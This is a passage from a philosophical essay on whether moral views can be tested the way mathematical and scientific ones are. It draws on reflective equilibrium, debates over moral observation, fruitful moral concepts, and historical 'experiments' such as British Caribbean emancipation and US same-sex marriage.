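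The principle also implies that if newborn babies feel pain, surgeons should relieve it. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain, and partly because the drugs seemed too dangerous. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications. The trial could have had the opposite result, so it did test the factual premises. But measuring babies' hormones could not show that their pain mattered as much as an adult's.

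A more useful verdict is that setting fire to a cat for fun is wrong. People can judge this directly, and it counts against the view that animals' suffering doesn't matter at all. It doesn't refute every rival view, though. Immanuel Kant also held that cruelty to animals is wrong, but because it makes people callous towards one another.

Other consequences do separate the principle from its rivals. If a hen in a cage suffers as much as a person with a broken arm, we have as much reason to help the hen. A parent who can either spare their own child an hour of pain or spare two other children an hour each of the same pain should apparently help the other two. Most parents would reject this. Defenders of the principle can reply that there is less suffering overall when parents look after their own children first, or that parents are biased. If defenders can use whichever reply suits the case,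 the parents' reaction can never count against the principle.

The verdicts that would favour this principle over its rivals are thus mostly ones that people dispute. Set theorists face a similar problem with V = L and projective determinacy, but they at least share a large body of mathematics that they can check without either axiom.

### Can we calibrate moral judgment?

Dehornoy could prove his theorems about braids without the assumption that had led to them. Our judgment about the burning cat has no such independent support. It comes from the same moral sense that makes the principle about suffering seem plausible. If that sense is faulty, the principle and the judgment may agree and both be wrong.

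A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and we have no prior view. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

If the second source only repeats the first, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance stays at 0.7.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepts that the method has the structure of ordinary science, but doubts that intuitions can serve as evidence in the way observations do. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at things of known size and shape and see how much it distorted them. To calibrate intuitions in this way, we would need correct answers to compare them with. Irikefe, in *The Calibration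 Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists Cummins's conditions for these answers. They must not come from the intuitions under test, or from experts whose own intuitions nobody has tested, and they must include cases on which not everyone already agrees. Cummins thinks that only a complete theory of the subject would meet these conditions, and that anyone who had such a theory would no longer need intuitions.

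Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist checks our vision with a chart, but the specialist has to see the chart too, so at some point we must rely on eyes that nobody has checked. Galileo's check of his telescope was also incomplete. He could test it on towers but not on lunar mountains, and opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson sees a difference between perception and intuition, because we can check sight against touch, whereas intuitions don't seem to divide into separate senses. Irikefe answers that nobody has shown that touch is reliable either. That is a fair reply to Cummins's conditions, but touch can be useful without such proof, because two fallible sources support each other as long as they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

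Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues have proposed a more modest kind of calibration, in which we test an instrument on cases where we can find the answers some other way, then trust it on similar cases. They think philosophers currently have no fruitful way to do this, but Irikefe disagrees. In ethics, it is hard to find test cases whose answers we can learn some other way.

Sarah McGrath raises the same problem about people. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes her argument that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting moral questions right. We can identify good weather forecasters because we find out whether it rained. Moral philosophers have no comparable record, and their long study of ethics hasn't led them to agree. McGrath infers that on hotly contested questions we have as much reason to suspect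 ourselves of error as to suspect our opponents. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) treats doubts about moral experts as a difficulty for realists, who might be expected to think that some people know the moral facts better than others.

McGrath later conceded Nathan King's point that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because so many of the opponents had money at stake in the slave trade. Nobody could compare the two sides' opinions with the moral facts, but we know from subjects with checkable answers that financial interests distort judgment, and it would be strange if moral questions were an exception. McGrath doubts that either side of any present-day controversy is as clearly compromised, but Sherman tentatively argues that opponents of same-sex marriage and of equality for women are.

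This is a partial check borrowed from other fields. We can use it to identify people to distrust, but a defender of slavery who had no financial stake in it and no false beliefs about race would pass.

### A coherent set of bad judgments

In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgments include the view that we are morally required to kill a person at random now and then. This person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly and end up with coherent principles that require random killing. If so, coherence is not enough to justify a moral view. McGrath adds that it isn't necessary either, since many people know that slavery is wrong without comparing that belief with general principles.

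In a review of McGrath's 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) accepts the second point but not the first. Phillips suggests that people who reason well from bad starting points are unlucky but may still be justified. Phillips would also apply reflective equilibrium to societies instead of individuals, so that people are justified if their views come from a sound process of collective reasoning. A society would probably correct the advocate of random killing, because almost nobody else shares that starting point, but it is less likely to correct a judgment that nearly everyone shares. McGrath notes that "slavery is unjust" would have seemed obviously false to countless people in the past who fully understood it.

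If reflective equilibrium starts only from judgments that are already justified, it cannot explain how we came to have those judgments. Kornblith endorses McGrath's observation that moral inquiry never starts from scratch in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*. Tristram McPherson goes further in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), arguing that the method is meant to describe our moral sensibilities, which is a different task from showing how moral knowledge is possible.

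Russell's method also takes for granted the consequences it starts from. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf complained that those who verify axioms by their clearer consequences never tell us how we know the consequences. His complaint is less worrying when the consequence is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

### Do moral facts explain what we observe?

One way to meet the demand for a check would be to show that moral facts affect what we observe. Gilbert Harman thought that they don't. In *Ethics and observation*, he imagines someone who turns a corner and sees young people set a cat alight. The onlooker doesn't have to work out that this is wrong, but can simply see it. Harman asks whether the onlooker is reacting to actual wrongness or only has a moral "sense" that comes from upbringing. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by, the best explanation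 of the trail includes a proton, so the trail is evidence that there was one. But to explain the onlooker's reaction, we seem to need only the fire, the cat and the onlooker's upbringing.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false. Sturgeon holds that what the young people did was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so to imagine that it wasn't wrong, we have to imagine them doing something that wasn't cruel. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) suggests petting the cat. The onlooker would not have thought that wrong, so the wrongness is relevant to explaining the onlooker's judgment.

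Sturgeon argued similarly that Hitler would not have ordered the murder of millions if he had not been morally depraved. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) includes another example, Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon attributes Woodworth's failure to his bad character.

These explanations sound natural, but they rely on a moral view we already hold. Someone who saw nothing wrong with burning cats would say that the onlooker is reacting to cruelty, and that cruelty to cats is permissible. Sturgeon could answer that the physicist also relies on a theory, since nobody can infer a proton from a trail without one. But the physicist can test that theory in other ways, such as by putting the chamber in a magnetic field and measuring how sharply the trail bends. It is hard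 to think of a similar test of whether the cruelty was wrong.

Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, is also unimpressed by Sturgeon's best-known example, that the injustice of slavery helps to explain why people came to oppose it. Their opposition has obvious explanations that don't rely on moral facts, and the only question is whether Sturgeon's is any better. By contrast, when a physicist uses mathematics to explain the moon's orbit, there is usually no attractive non-mathematical alternative.

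McGrath instead replies that we can gain moral knowledge in all the ways we gain ordinary empirical knowledge. If you believe that it is seriously wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home, and then learn that the most conscientious person you know has done so, it may be reasonable to become less sure of your view. An observation that could have turned out otherwise has then counted against a moral belief.

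Phillips finds this persuasive but notes that the observation matters only if we assume the person is morally upstanding. Kornblith adds that such examples presuppose some moral knowledge, since we need it to recognise a decent person. The check can reveal an error in one moral belief by comparing it with another, but not if both contain the same error.

Kornblith thinks some moral knowledge may come from an inborn capacity. If the person serving a pie takes a much larger piece than anyone else, the others see at once that this isn't fair. Some researchers find the beginnings of such judgments in other species, and in one experiment capuchin monkeys punished those who had more. Psychologists could weigh the pieces to test how reliably people notice unequal shares, but this wouldn't show whether the shares are unfair. A larger piece might be fair, for instance, if the server baked the pie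 and the others arrived uninvited.

### Is mathematics any more secure?

Clarke-Doane argues that people who contrast ethics with mathematics in this way overestimate mathematics. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms, and we could prove theorems from moral axioms too. Mathematical axioms are also not self-evident. The axiom of replacement, part of ZFC, implies that if we replace each member of a set with another object according to a rule, the new objects also form a set. This yields sets so enormous that the logician George Boolos wrote that even a relatively small one probably doesn't exist. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson did not accept that every natural number has a successor.

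Such dissenters are few, but Clarke-Doane replies that few mathematicians have a serious view about which axioms are true, and that those who do are known for disagreeing. Moral disagreements often follow people's religion or interests, so we can partly explain them away. Disagreements about axioms are more troubling because they mostly don't follow either.

Mordehai Milgrom rejects dark matter and proposes a different law of gravity, but he accepts the same astronomical data as everyone else. Experts on axioms, by contrast, can disagree about the evidence itself. Gödel found consequences of V = L implausible, Ronald Jensen called the axiom very attractive, and Harvey Friedman denies having any direct intuitions about such complicated sets. Two people who disagree about the hen are in much the same position.

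In *Morality is not like mathematics*, Gill rejects the analogy, including Clarke-Doane's version. The analogy does seem fair for higher set theory, but arithmetic is different. Clarke-Doane replies that sums like 1 + 1 = 2 settle very little, since even Nelson accepted them, and that ethics has equally safe and uninformative truths, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong. But mathematicians can also reach agreement on claims that are far from obvious. Odlyzko and te Riele's refutation of Mertens's conjecture, for instance, settled the matter for everyone. It is hard to name a moral principle that all its supporters have had to abandon in this way.

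Phillips suggests that the safest moral claims are about reasons, such as the claim that the pain an action causes is a reason against it. Perhaps nobody has ever sincerely denied this claim. But it doesn't imply that everyone's pain counts equally, or specify how much any pain counts against other considerations, so it decides few cases.

Clarke-Doane thinks ethics is better off than mathematics in one respect. Numbers can't cause our beliefs, so it is hard to explain how our beliefs about them come to be reliable, whereas moral claims are about people and actions, which we can observe. Critics such as Sharon Street reply that we observe the actions but not their wrongness, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the forces that shaped our values had led us to the moral truth. Clarke-Doane compares wrongness with the property of being a restaurant. That property probably has no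 effects beyond those of the cooking, serving and paying, yet no philosopher thinks it impossible to explain how we recognise restaurants. But people largely agree about what makes something a restaurant, which they don't about what makes an action wrong, so the comparison offers limited reassurance.

Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if we could check moral facts, we would still have to decide what to do. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five. We can describe another standard, "ought*", by which we ought* not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts must still choose which standard to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't settle the choice, because we also ought* to do what we ought* to do.

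Some philosophers would object that knowing what we ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If settling what to do is a matter of knowing one more fact, then there is also an alternative, "settling*", and we still have to choose between them. If settling is a commitment, then knowledge is not what ends our deliberation.

Mathematicians can often avoid such choices. Pure mathematicians no longer argue about whether Euclid's parallel postulate is true, because they can study geometries in which it holds and others in which it fails. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, thinks that we can treat disputes over the axiom of choice in the same way. But nobody can both kill the one person and refrain from doing so. Clarke-Doane also counts aesthetics and prudence as practical, like ethics. Mathematical taste arguably belongs with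 them, because a mathematician has only one career and must decide which conjecture to spend it on, even if there are many universes of sets.

### Can a moral concept be fruitful?

Ethics may resemble mathematics more closely in its concepts. Mathematicians accepted the Legendre symbol because it was useful, and some moral concepts seem to have been accepted for the same reason.

In an August 1941 broadcast about German massacres in the Soviet Union, Winston Churchill spoke of "a crime without a name". Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book, combining the Greek for a people or race with the Latin for killing. He used it for a coordinated plan to destroy a group by attacking the foundations of its life. With this concept, people could see starvation rations, school closures, forced deportations and mass shootings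 as parts of one policy, and explain why an occupier would take measures that made little military sense.

It also made a new prohibition possible. The Nuremberg judges limited crimes against humanity to acts connected with the war, so they did not convict anyone for persecuting German Jews before it began. The Genocide Convention of 1948 also applies in peacetime. In 1998 Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor, became the first person convicted of genocide by an international tribunal after a trial.

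Yet diplomats negotiated the legal definition of genocide. The Convention covers national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones, which the Soviet Union and others opposed including. Most of the people killed under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia were therefore not legally victims of genocide, and the genocide convictions of two of its leaders in 2018 concerned only the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. Number theorists changed the definition of "prime" because one property explained the important facts, but it is hard to argue that leaving out political groups explains anything about mass killing.

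The second concept comes from Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which draws on a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly groped her. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no words for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The state refused her claim. The next year, a group of women in Ithaca found that they all had similar stories. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before choosing "sexual harassment", which would cover both subtle and blatant behaviour.

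Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation a *hermeneutical injustice*, meaning that a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents somebody from understanding or communicating their own experience. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did not harm him. Once women had the concept, they could see that what each had thought was a private misfortune was part of a pattern, and could explain why so many of them left their jobs. Lawyers could argue that such treatment was a form of sex discrimination, and the US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1986.

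In both cases the problem existed before the concept, as cubic equations existed before complex numbers. Wood needed a word to put on her form before anyone had proposed one. Women who had no part in coining the term also recognised their own experience in it, which is fairly independent evidence that it picked out something real.

But a bad concept can be just as productive. Early in the twentieth century the American psychologist Henry Goddard argued that "feeble-mindedness" was a single inherited condition that caused much poverty, drunkenness, crime and prostitution. The idea was part medical and part moral. It let officials see many problems as one, it seemed to explain why the same families stayed poor, and it led to surveys, intelligence tests, institutions and laws. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them under this label. One was Carrie Buck, whom Virginia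 had put in an institution after she became pregnant, by her account through rape. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise her, partly on the ground that her baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll, was feeble-minded too.

This concept did fail a factual test, because there was no single inherited condition for it to describe. But we can't rely on factual tests to expose every bad concept. From the early seventeenth century, English judges treated bringing the government into contempt as the crime of seditious libel, even when what was published was true. Seditious libel applied to real pamphlets and ballads, required no false belief about them and produced a large body of case law. Parliament abolished the offence only in 2009.

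Pinder judged concepts by whether they help people reach their goals. By that test, the concept of seditious libel was fruitful for governments that wanted to silence critics, and the concept of sexual harassment was fruitful for women who wanted to keep their jobs. To prefer the second concept, we have to judge the goals as well. We might ask the people who live under each concept whether it has helped or harmed them. Carmita Wood would presumably have said she was helped, and Carrie Buck that she was harmed. But to treat their answers as a test, we must already accept that Buck's suffering counted as much as anyone else's.

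## Can experiments in living test a moral view?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed that people should deliberately seek the kind of evidence that Carmita Wood got from lacking a concept and Carrie Buck got from living under one. He argued that because everyone is fallible, people should be as free to try different ways of living as to hold different opinions, and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically".

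Mill required that the experimenters not injure anyone else. He expected only a few experiments to improve on what people already did, but thought that society would stagnate without those few. He considered the Mormon experiment with polygamy a step backwards, especially for women, but still opposed suppressing it by force as long as anyone unhappy with it could leave.

### Mill as his own test case

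Mill's own upbringing had been one such experiment. His father, James Mill, was a friend and follower of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that pleasures differ only in amount. Bentham wrote that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry. James Mill started his son on Greek at the age of three, kept him away from other boys, and brought him up to work for the general happiness. In 1826, when he was twenty, the younger Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and was depressed for months. In his *Autobiography*, he recounts that the gloom began to lift when he wept over a passage in a French writer's memoirs about a boy whose father dies. Wordsworth's poetry later helped him more.

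Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats this crisis as evidence against Bentham's theory. She thinks a theory of the good should help people who live by it understand themselves and get through a crisis. The only remedy Mill could draw from Bentham's theory was to find more pleasure, but his trouble was that he had stopped enjoying things. He recovered by cultivating feelings that had no special importance in the theory, and came to believe that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. According to Anderson, these higher pleasures involve recognising that something is excellent, so a theory that defines the good without any evaluative terms cannot account for them. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, also uses the failures of development that Mill recorded to interpret his mature account of happiness.

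In one respect this was a good test. Mill believed the theory when the crisis began, so he had no wish to see it fail, and he didn't have to reject it to notice that he was miserable. But it is unclear whether the theory caused his misery. He had been editing five volumes of Bentham's writings on legal evidence, and his friend Alexander Bain blamed overwork for the breakdown. Some later readers blame his father, James Mill, because the story that made him cry involved a father's death. Poetry might have helped any exhausted young man, whatever his philosophy. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare several children raised on Bentham's principles, some with more rest and kinder fathers.

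### Moral rules as hypotheses

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, extended the idea from ways of life to moral rules. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he wrote that a moral law is "not something to swear by and stick to at all hazards". He thought of it as a hypothesis about how to respond to a certain kind of situation, which we test by acting on it. Parents who hit their children for disobeying, for instance, may expect them to become honest and considerate. If the children get better at lying instead, the parents have a reason to change the rule. They may also question why they cared so much about obedience. Dewey thought that experience can change our ends as well as our means.

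Philip Kitcher applies a similar view to the whole history of morality in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Kitcher regards ethics as a social technology that early human groups developed because people's failures to respond to one another's needs kept causing conflict. Different groups tried different codes, and a change counts as progress if it deals with such problems better. In later work Kitcher adds that everyone affected should have a say, in a discussion where people are well informed and try to accommodate one another. An obvious difficulty for the historical part of this account is that a code can also spread because its followers have better weapons.

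Ryan Muldoon is more interested in how a society can learn from variety. In 2009 Muldoon and Michael Weisberg simulated scientists exploring an unfamiliar field, and found that a community made more progress when it included mavericks who avoided approaches others had already tried. Muldoon argues similarly that if many groups try Mill's experiments in living, each can learn from the others' results without running all the risks itself. But this works only if the groups can agree on which results are good, and the groups in the largest moral experiment of the nineteenth century could not agree.

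### The "mighty experiment"

In May 1833 the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, asked Parliament to free about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, and called the plan a "mighty experiment". Both sides had been predicting its results for years. Many abolitionists agreed with Adam Smith that free workers cost less in the end than slaves, because they gain something by working harder. They expected the plantations to produce at least as much sugar as before. Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would grow their own food and do little else, and that the sugar industry would collapse. Some also predicted a massacre of the white population.

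Both sides were thinking of Haiti, where enslaved people had freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791 and sugar exports had since almost ceased. According to *Emancipation to Indenture*, neither British officials nor abolitionist groups wanted more poor peasant societies like Haiti. The abolitionists considered modelling the islands on the English countryside, with landlords, tenant farmers and labourers, but decided to keep the plantations. Their leaders conceded that making freed people work regularly for wages would require police and vagrancy laws.

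The law took effect on 1 August 1834. It gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. McDonald's *Between Slavery and Freedom* explains that only children under six became free at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to keep working for the same owner for four to six years, typically for about 45 unpaid hours a week. Griffith-Hughes's *A Mighty Experiment* (2003) describes the purpose as turning slaves into wage labourers. Owners lost the right to punish their workers to magistrates paid by the British government. According to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*, Jamaica had only about sixty of these magistrates, although around half of all the slaves under British rule lived there. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone immediately.

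Two Quaker campaigners, Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey, went to see how apprenticeship was working. They complained in *The West Indies in 1837* that local law fined a master at most three pounds for injuring an apprentice, and that the fine went to the island's treasury. Sturge also helped a young Jamaican apprentice, James Williams, publish an account of being flogged and forced to walk a treadmill. An official inquiry largely confirmed his account. After a public campaign, the colonies ended apprenticeship on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

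Then sugar production fell. By the economic historian Stanley Engerman's figures, Jamaica made about 68,000 tons a year in the last decade of slavery and about 33,000 a year from 1839 to 1846. Output fell by more than 40% in British Guiana, but rose by 5 to 10% in Barbados and Antigua and by about a fifth in Trinidad. Britain's imports of sugar from its West Indian colonies fell from an average of 3.6 million hundredweight a year between 1814 and 1834 to 2.2 million in 1840.

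Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, attributes much of the difference between colonies to how much land was available. In small, crowded islands such as Barbados, freed people had little choice but to work for the planters. Where land was available, many of them left. (Trinidad also had plenty of land, but its soil was fertile and it attracted workers from elsewhere.) Jamaica had 2,014 black freeholders in 1838 and more than 50,000 in 1859, according to Country Studies, a series of reference works. Higher wages did not bring back those who had left, and Emmer thinks higher wages sometimes led people to work less. A family that needs five shillings a week in cash has to work five days at a shilling a day, but only four at one shilling and threepence.

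### Why the fall in output did not refute abolition

The defenders of slavery had predicted more accurately than the abolitionists what would happen to sugar in most of the region, although the massacre they had feared never came. Emmer writes that the dismayed abolitionists blamed the planters and the government when they should have blamed their own unrealistic expectations. Yet Parliament did not consider bringing slavery back, and hardly anyone now thinks it should have.

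Some abolitionists did choose a new goal after missing their old one, but the people they had freed had never shared the old goal of keeping up exports. At Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans joined a rising that had begun as a plan to strike for wages. Its leader, Samuel Sharpe, reportedly said before his execution that he would rather die on the gallows than live in slavery. Their purpose was therefore on record before emancipation began. After 1838, freed people tried to keep women and children out of the cane fields, to work for whom they liked and to live where no planter could evict them. By those aims, the experiment was going well for a family that grew its own yams on former cane land.

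*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines these disputes in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each place, people disagreed about both what free labour meant and whether it worked. Many white abolitionists would have been satisfied with wages and a disciplined workforce. Anderson argues that by resisting such terms, freed people gained more freedom than the abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about what they could do.

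In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill later proposed that, to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. By that test, the freed people's opinion should count rather than the planters', because only the freed people had experienced both slavery and freedom. If workers give up income to leave an employer, that is good evidence of what they think of the job. Emmer takes the same choice as a sign that slavery had failed to prepare people for a market economy, and concludes that their standard of living, life expectancy and schooling declined. But he also reports that there are no records of their incomes, births or deaths, so the evidence for this is circumstantial. Population figures for Jamaica as a whole fit poorly with the claim about life expectancy. The enslaved population fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834, mainly because deaths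 exceeded births. The island's total population grew from about 377,000 in 1844 to 441,000 in 1861, despite a cholera epidemic that killed tens of thousands.

Sugar would have been a poor measure of how the workers were doing even if everyone had agreed to use it. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) studies fourteen British sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913, when the price of sugar collapsed. In colonies where the land was badly suited to cane, the planters lost power, wages rose by 20% and the share of people in prison halved. Where the land suited cane, the planters stayed in control and wages fell by 24%.

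Observers elsewhere cited whichever results they preferred. American slaveholders pointed to the ruined estates of Jamaica. American abolitionists held celebrations every August, and Dexter Gabriel's *Jubilee's Experiment* mentions a speaker from Indiana who ranked emancipation in the British Caribbean second only to the death of Christ. The economic failure has since become a point in abolition's favour. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that we can call abolitionism the greatest moral achievement in history because slavery was profitable and abolishing it generally went against economic self-interest. If abolition had made sugar cheaper, we might suspect that the British had ended slavery for that reason.

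The experiment did refute the forecast that free workers would keep every plantation going at a lower cost. Anyone who supported abolition only for that reason should have reconsidered in the 1840s. But most people who signed petitions against slavery thought it was a sin, and that belief did not depend on the price of sugar.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Same-sex marriage is a recent experiment with better data. Massachusetts became the first American state to allow it in 2004. Good Morning America's *20 years of marriage rights for same-sex couples. Research disputes apocalyptic fears* quotes two predictions from that time. President George W. Bush said that cutting marriage off from its cultural, religious and natural roots would weaken its good influence on society. Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, told Congress that the change might affect the development of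 children. Others predicted that fewer men and women would marry each other and more would divorce.

Other states followed at different times until 2015, when the Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country. Researchers could therefore compare states that had changed their laws with states that had not. Suppose the number of weddings per thousand people falls from 8 to 7 in a state after it changes its law. If it also falls from 8 to 7 in states that kept the old law, the new law probably made no difference.

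For the twentieth anniversary, a team from UCLA and RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed 96 studies and analysed national data from 2000 to 2014. *Same-sex marriage has caused no harms to different-sex couples* (2024) summarises the results. The team found no fall in marriage among different-sex couples, no consistent evidence that more of them divorced, and no increase in the number living together unmarried. High-school seniors' attitudes towards marriage improved slightly, if they changed at all. Same-sex couples had more stable relationships, higher earnings and better health insurance. Smith, in *Same-Sex Marriage in the United States*, adds that suicide attempts among teenagers declined. Benjamin Karney, who led the work with Melanie Zaber, says in the Los Angeles Times' *These researchers examined 20 years of data on same-sex marriage* (2024) that none of the 96 studies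 found any harm.

The team also estimated that new marriages among different-sex couples rose by 1 to 2%. Zaber told the Los Angeles Times that this was a bit surprising and that they could not test any of the possible explanations. The rise may not be a real effect. *The results are in, and same-sex marriage was a win for children*, an article by a member of the team on the campaign site Why Marriage Matters, reports that they could find no effect on marriage, cohabitation or divorce however they did the analysis. The absence of harm on these measures is much better established than any benefit to different-sex couples.

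Even that finding has limits. If weddings in Massachusetts changed how people in Texas thought about marriage, a comparison between the two states would not show the change. The team's data also end ten years after the first weddings, a short time in the history of an institution. But the opponents had forecast serious damage, and researchers who looked for it in many ways did not find it.

This was a fair test of the forecasts. In *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage*, Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues distinguish the debate about consequences from the question of whether fair and equal treatment requires opening marriage to same-sex couples. Many supporters thought it does, and many opponents thought marriage is by its nature the union of a man and a woman. Neither belief is about divorce rates. If marriage among different-sex couples had fallen by 2%, few supporters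 would have concluded that same-sex couples should lose the right to marry. Similarly, women who go to university tend to marry later, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to keep women out of university.

Researchers and activists also disagreed about which results would be good. Badgett and colleagues describe a third group, mostly within the LGBTQ+ community, who saw marriage as patriarchal and feared the campaign would stigmatise people who stayed single. A rise in the marriage rate would reassure conservatives but might disappoint this group, much as a fall in sugar exports could please a Jamaican farmer and alarm a planter.

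Still, the evidence did affect the moral argument. Many people opposed same-sex marriage because they believed that it would damage other families and that this damage would justify forbidding it. The first claim has failed, so anyone who relied on it needs another argument. Good Morning America asked Sarah Parshall Perry of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, whether conservatives still wanted to undo the change. She said no serious conservative scholar was calling for that, but the reason she gave was respect for legal precedent.

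### Volunteers, conscripts and lasting harm

Emancipation and same-sex marriage were changes in the law. Mill mostly had in mind smaller experiments by people who choose to take part. These do less damage if they fail, but they are harder to learn from. Suppose 1,000 people join a commune, 700 leave because they hate it, and 270 of the remaining 300 say it is a good way to live. A visitor would find that 90% of the members approve, although the life suited only 27% of those who tried it.

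The Israeli kibbutzim show how much self-selection can matter. For decades their members shared everything more or less equally, whatever work they did, though most kibbutzim have since introduced differences in pay. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members, who could earn more outside, were the most likely to leave. Even the original members had been unusually idealistic. The people who stayed were therefore not representative of the wider population, and their opinions would have been poor evidence of whether equal sharing is a good rule for a whole country. Members' children, who in many kibbutzim slept in communal houses away from their parents, had not chosen to take part.

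A law that applies to everyone avoids the problem of selection, but only by forcing people to take part. James Williams never agreed to test whether apprenticeship was a good preparation for freedom. A chemist whose hypothesis is wrong can discard the mixture and start again, but American states that repealed their sterilisation laws could do nothing for most of the people they had sterilised. Mill's own rule that experimenters must not injure others would have ruled out setting up slavery as an experiment to find out whether it was wrong.

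Deciding when to stop such an experiment also requires a moral view. Apprenticeship ended early because people in Britain came to see the flogging of apprentices as an outrage. Someone who thought Williams's pain didn't matter could have read the same testimony and let the trial run for its full six years.

Laws can also produce the approval that seems to vindicate them. Badgett and colleagues report that a majority of American adults opposed same-sex marriage as recently as 2010 and that over 70% supported it by 2021. Perhaps people changed their minds after seeing the results, or perhaps they just got used to it. Anderson (2014, *Interview by Simon Cushing*) suggests a better explanation than habit. When gay people came out, their relatives and colleagues learned that someone they already loved and trusted was gay, which contradicted what they had believed about gay people. They could learn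 this before the law changed, so the shift in opinion is better evidence than it would be if it had merely followed the law, though we can't tell from polls alone how much of the shift happened this way.

### Would slavery have been right if emancipation had failed?

A moral realist can object that slavery would have been wrong even if the freed people had all ended up poorer, sicker and unhappier than before. If no result could have shown that slavery was right, then emancipation did not test whether it was wrong.

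In 1965 the British Parliament suspended hanging for murder for five years, and this moral experiment met the same difficulty. The number of killings rose, but in December 1969 Parliament made the change permanent. Some members doubted that ending hanging had caused the rise. Others thought that the state should not execute anybody, so the figures could not have settled the matter for them.

A follower of Dewey might ask the realist whether we would still be so sure that slavery is wrong if freed people, after several generations of real freedom and good information, had overwhelmingly asked to become slaves again. The realist could answer that slavery can damage people so badly that they accept it, or that nobody can have a right to own another person, even with that person's consent. But the example is hard to imagine because we are confident about what enslaved people want. Much of the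 case against slavery rests on what they want, which is a matter of fact, and Sharpe and his followers had provided a good deal of evidence about it.

The realist is probably right about the basic claim that slavery is wrong. But that claim doesn't settle whether apprenticeship was a form of slavery, or whether a planter could fairly make a family's home depend on its work in the fields. In 1833 many abolitionists accepted apprenticeship as a step towards freedom, but by 1838 they were calling it slavery under another name. They changed their minds because of what happened to the apprentices. In this part of ethics, "slavery is wrong" plays the role that 2 + 2 = 4 played for Russell. People hold it fixed and use experience to find out which other rules are compatible with it.

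### Can wider participation correct the bias?

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how we can recognise moral progress without assuming that our present views are right. She proposes that we judge the process that changed people's minds. If they changed their minds because they learned something, we have a reason to think the new view is better. She names two ways of learning, experiments in living and reducing bias.

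John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", is one of Anderson's examples of bias. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about his work in the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only late in life, after others had begun to challenge the trade seriously. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) argues that arguments from principle, including the Golden Rule, mostly failed to persuade people who benefited from slavery. They began to listen when protest and resistance forced them to answer the people they had wronged. She concludes that everyone affected by a moral experiment should help design it and interpret the results.

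This is a good reply to the worry about who judges. Planters on a committee would mostly make the same mistakes. Freed people had interests of their own, so they could be wrong too, but they were unlikely to overlook what the planters overlooked.

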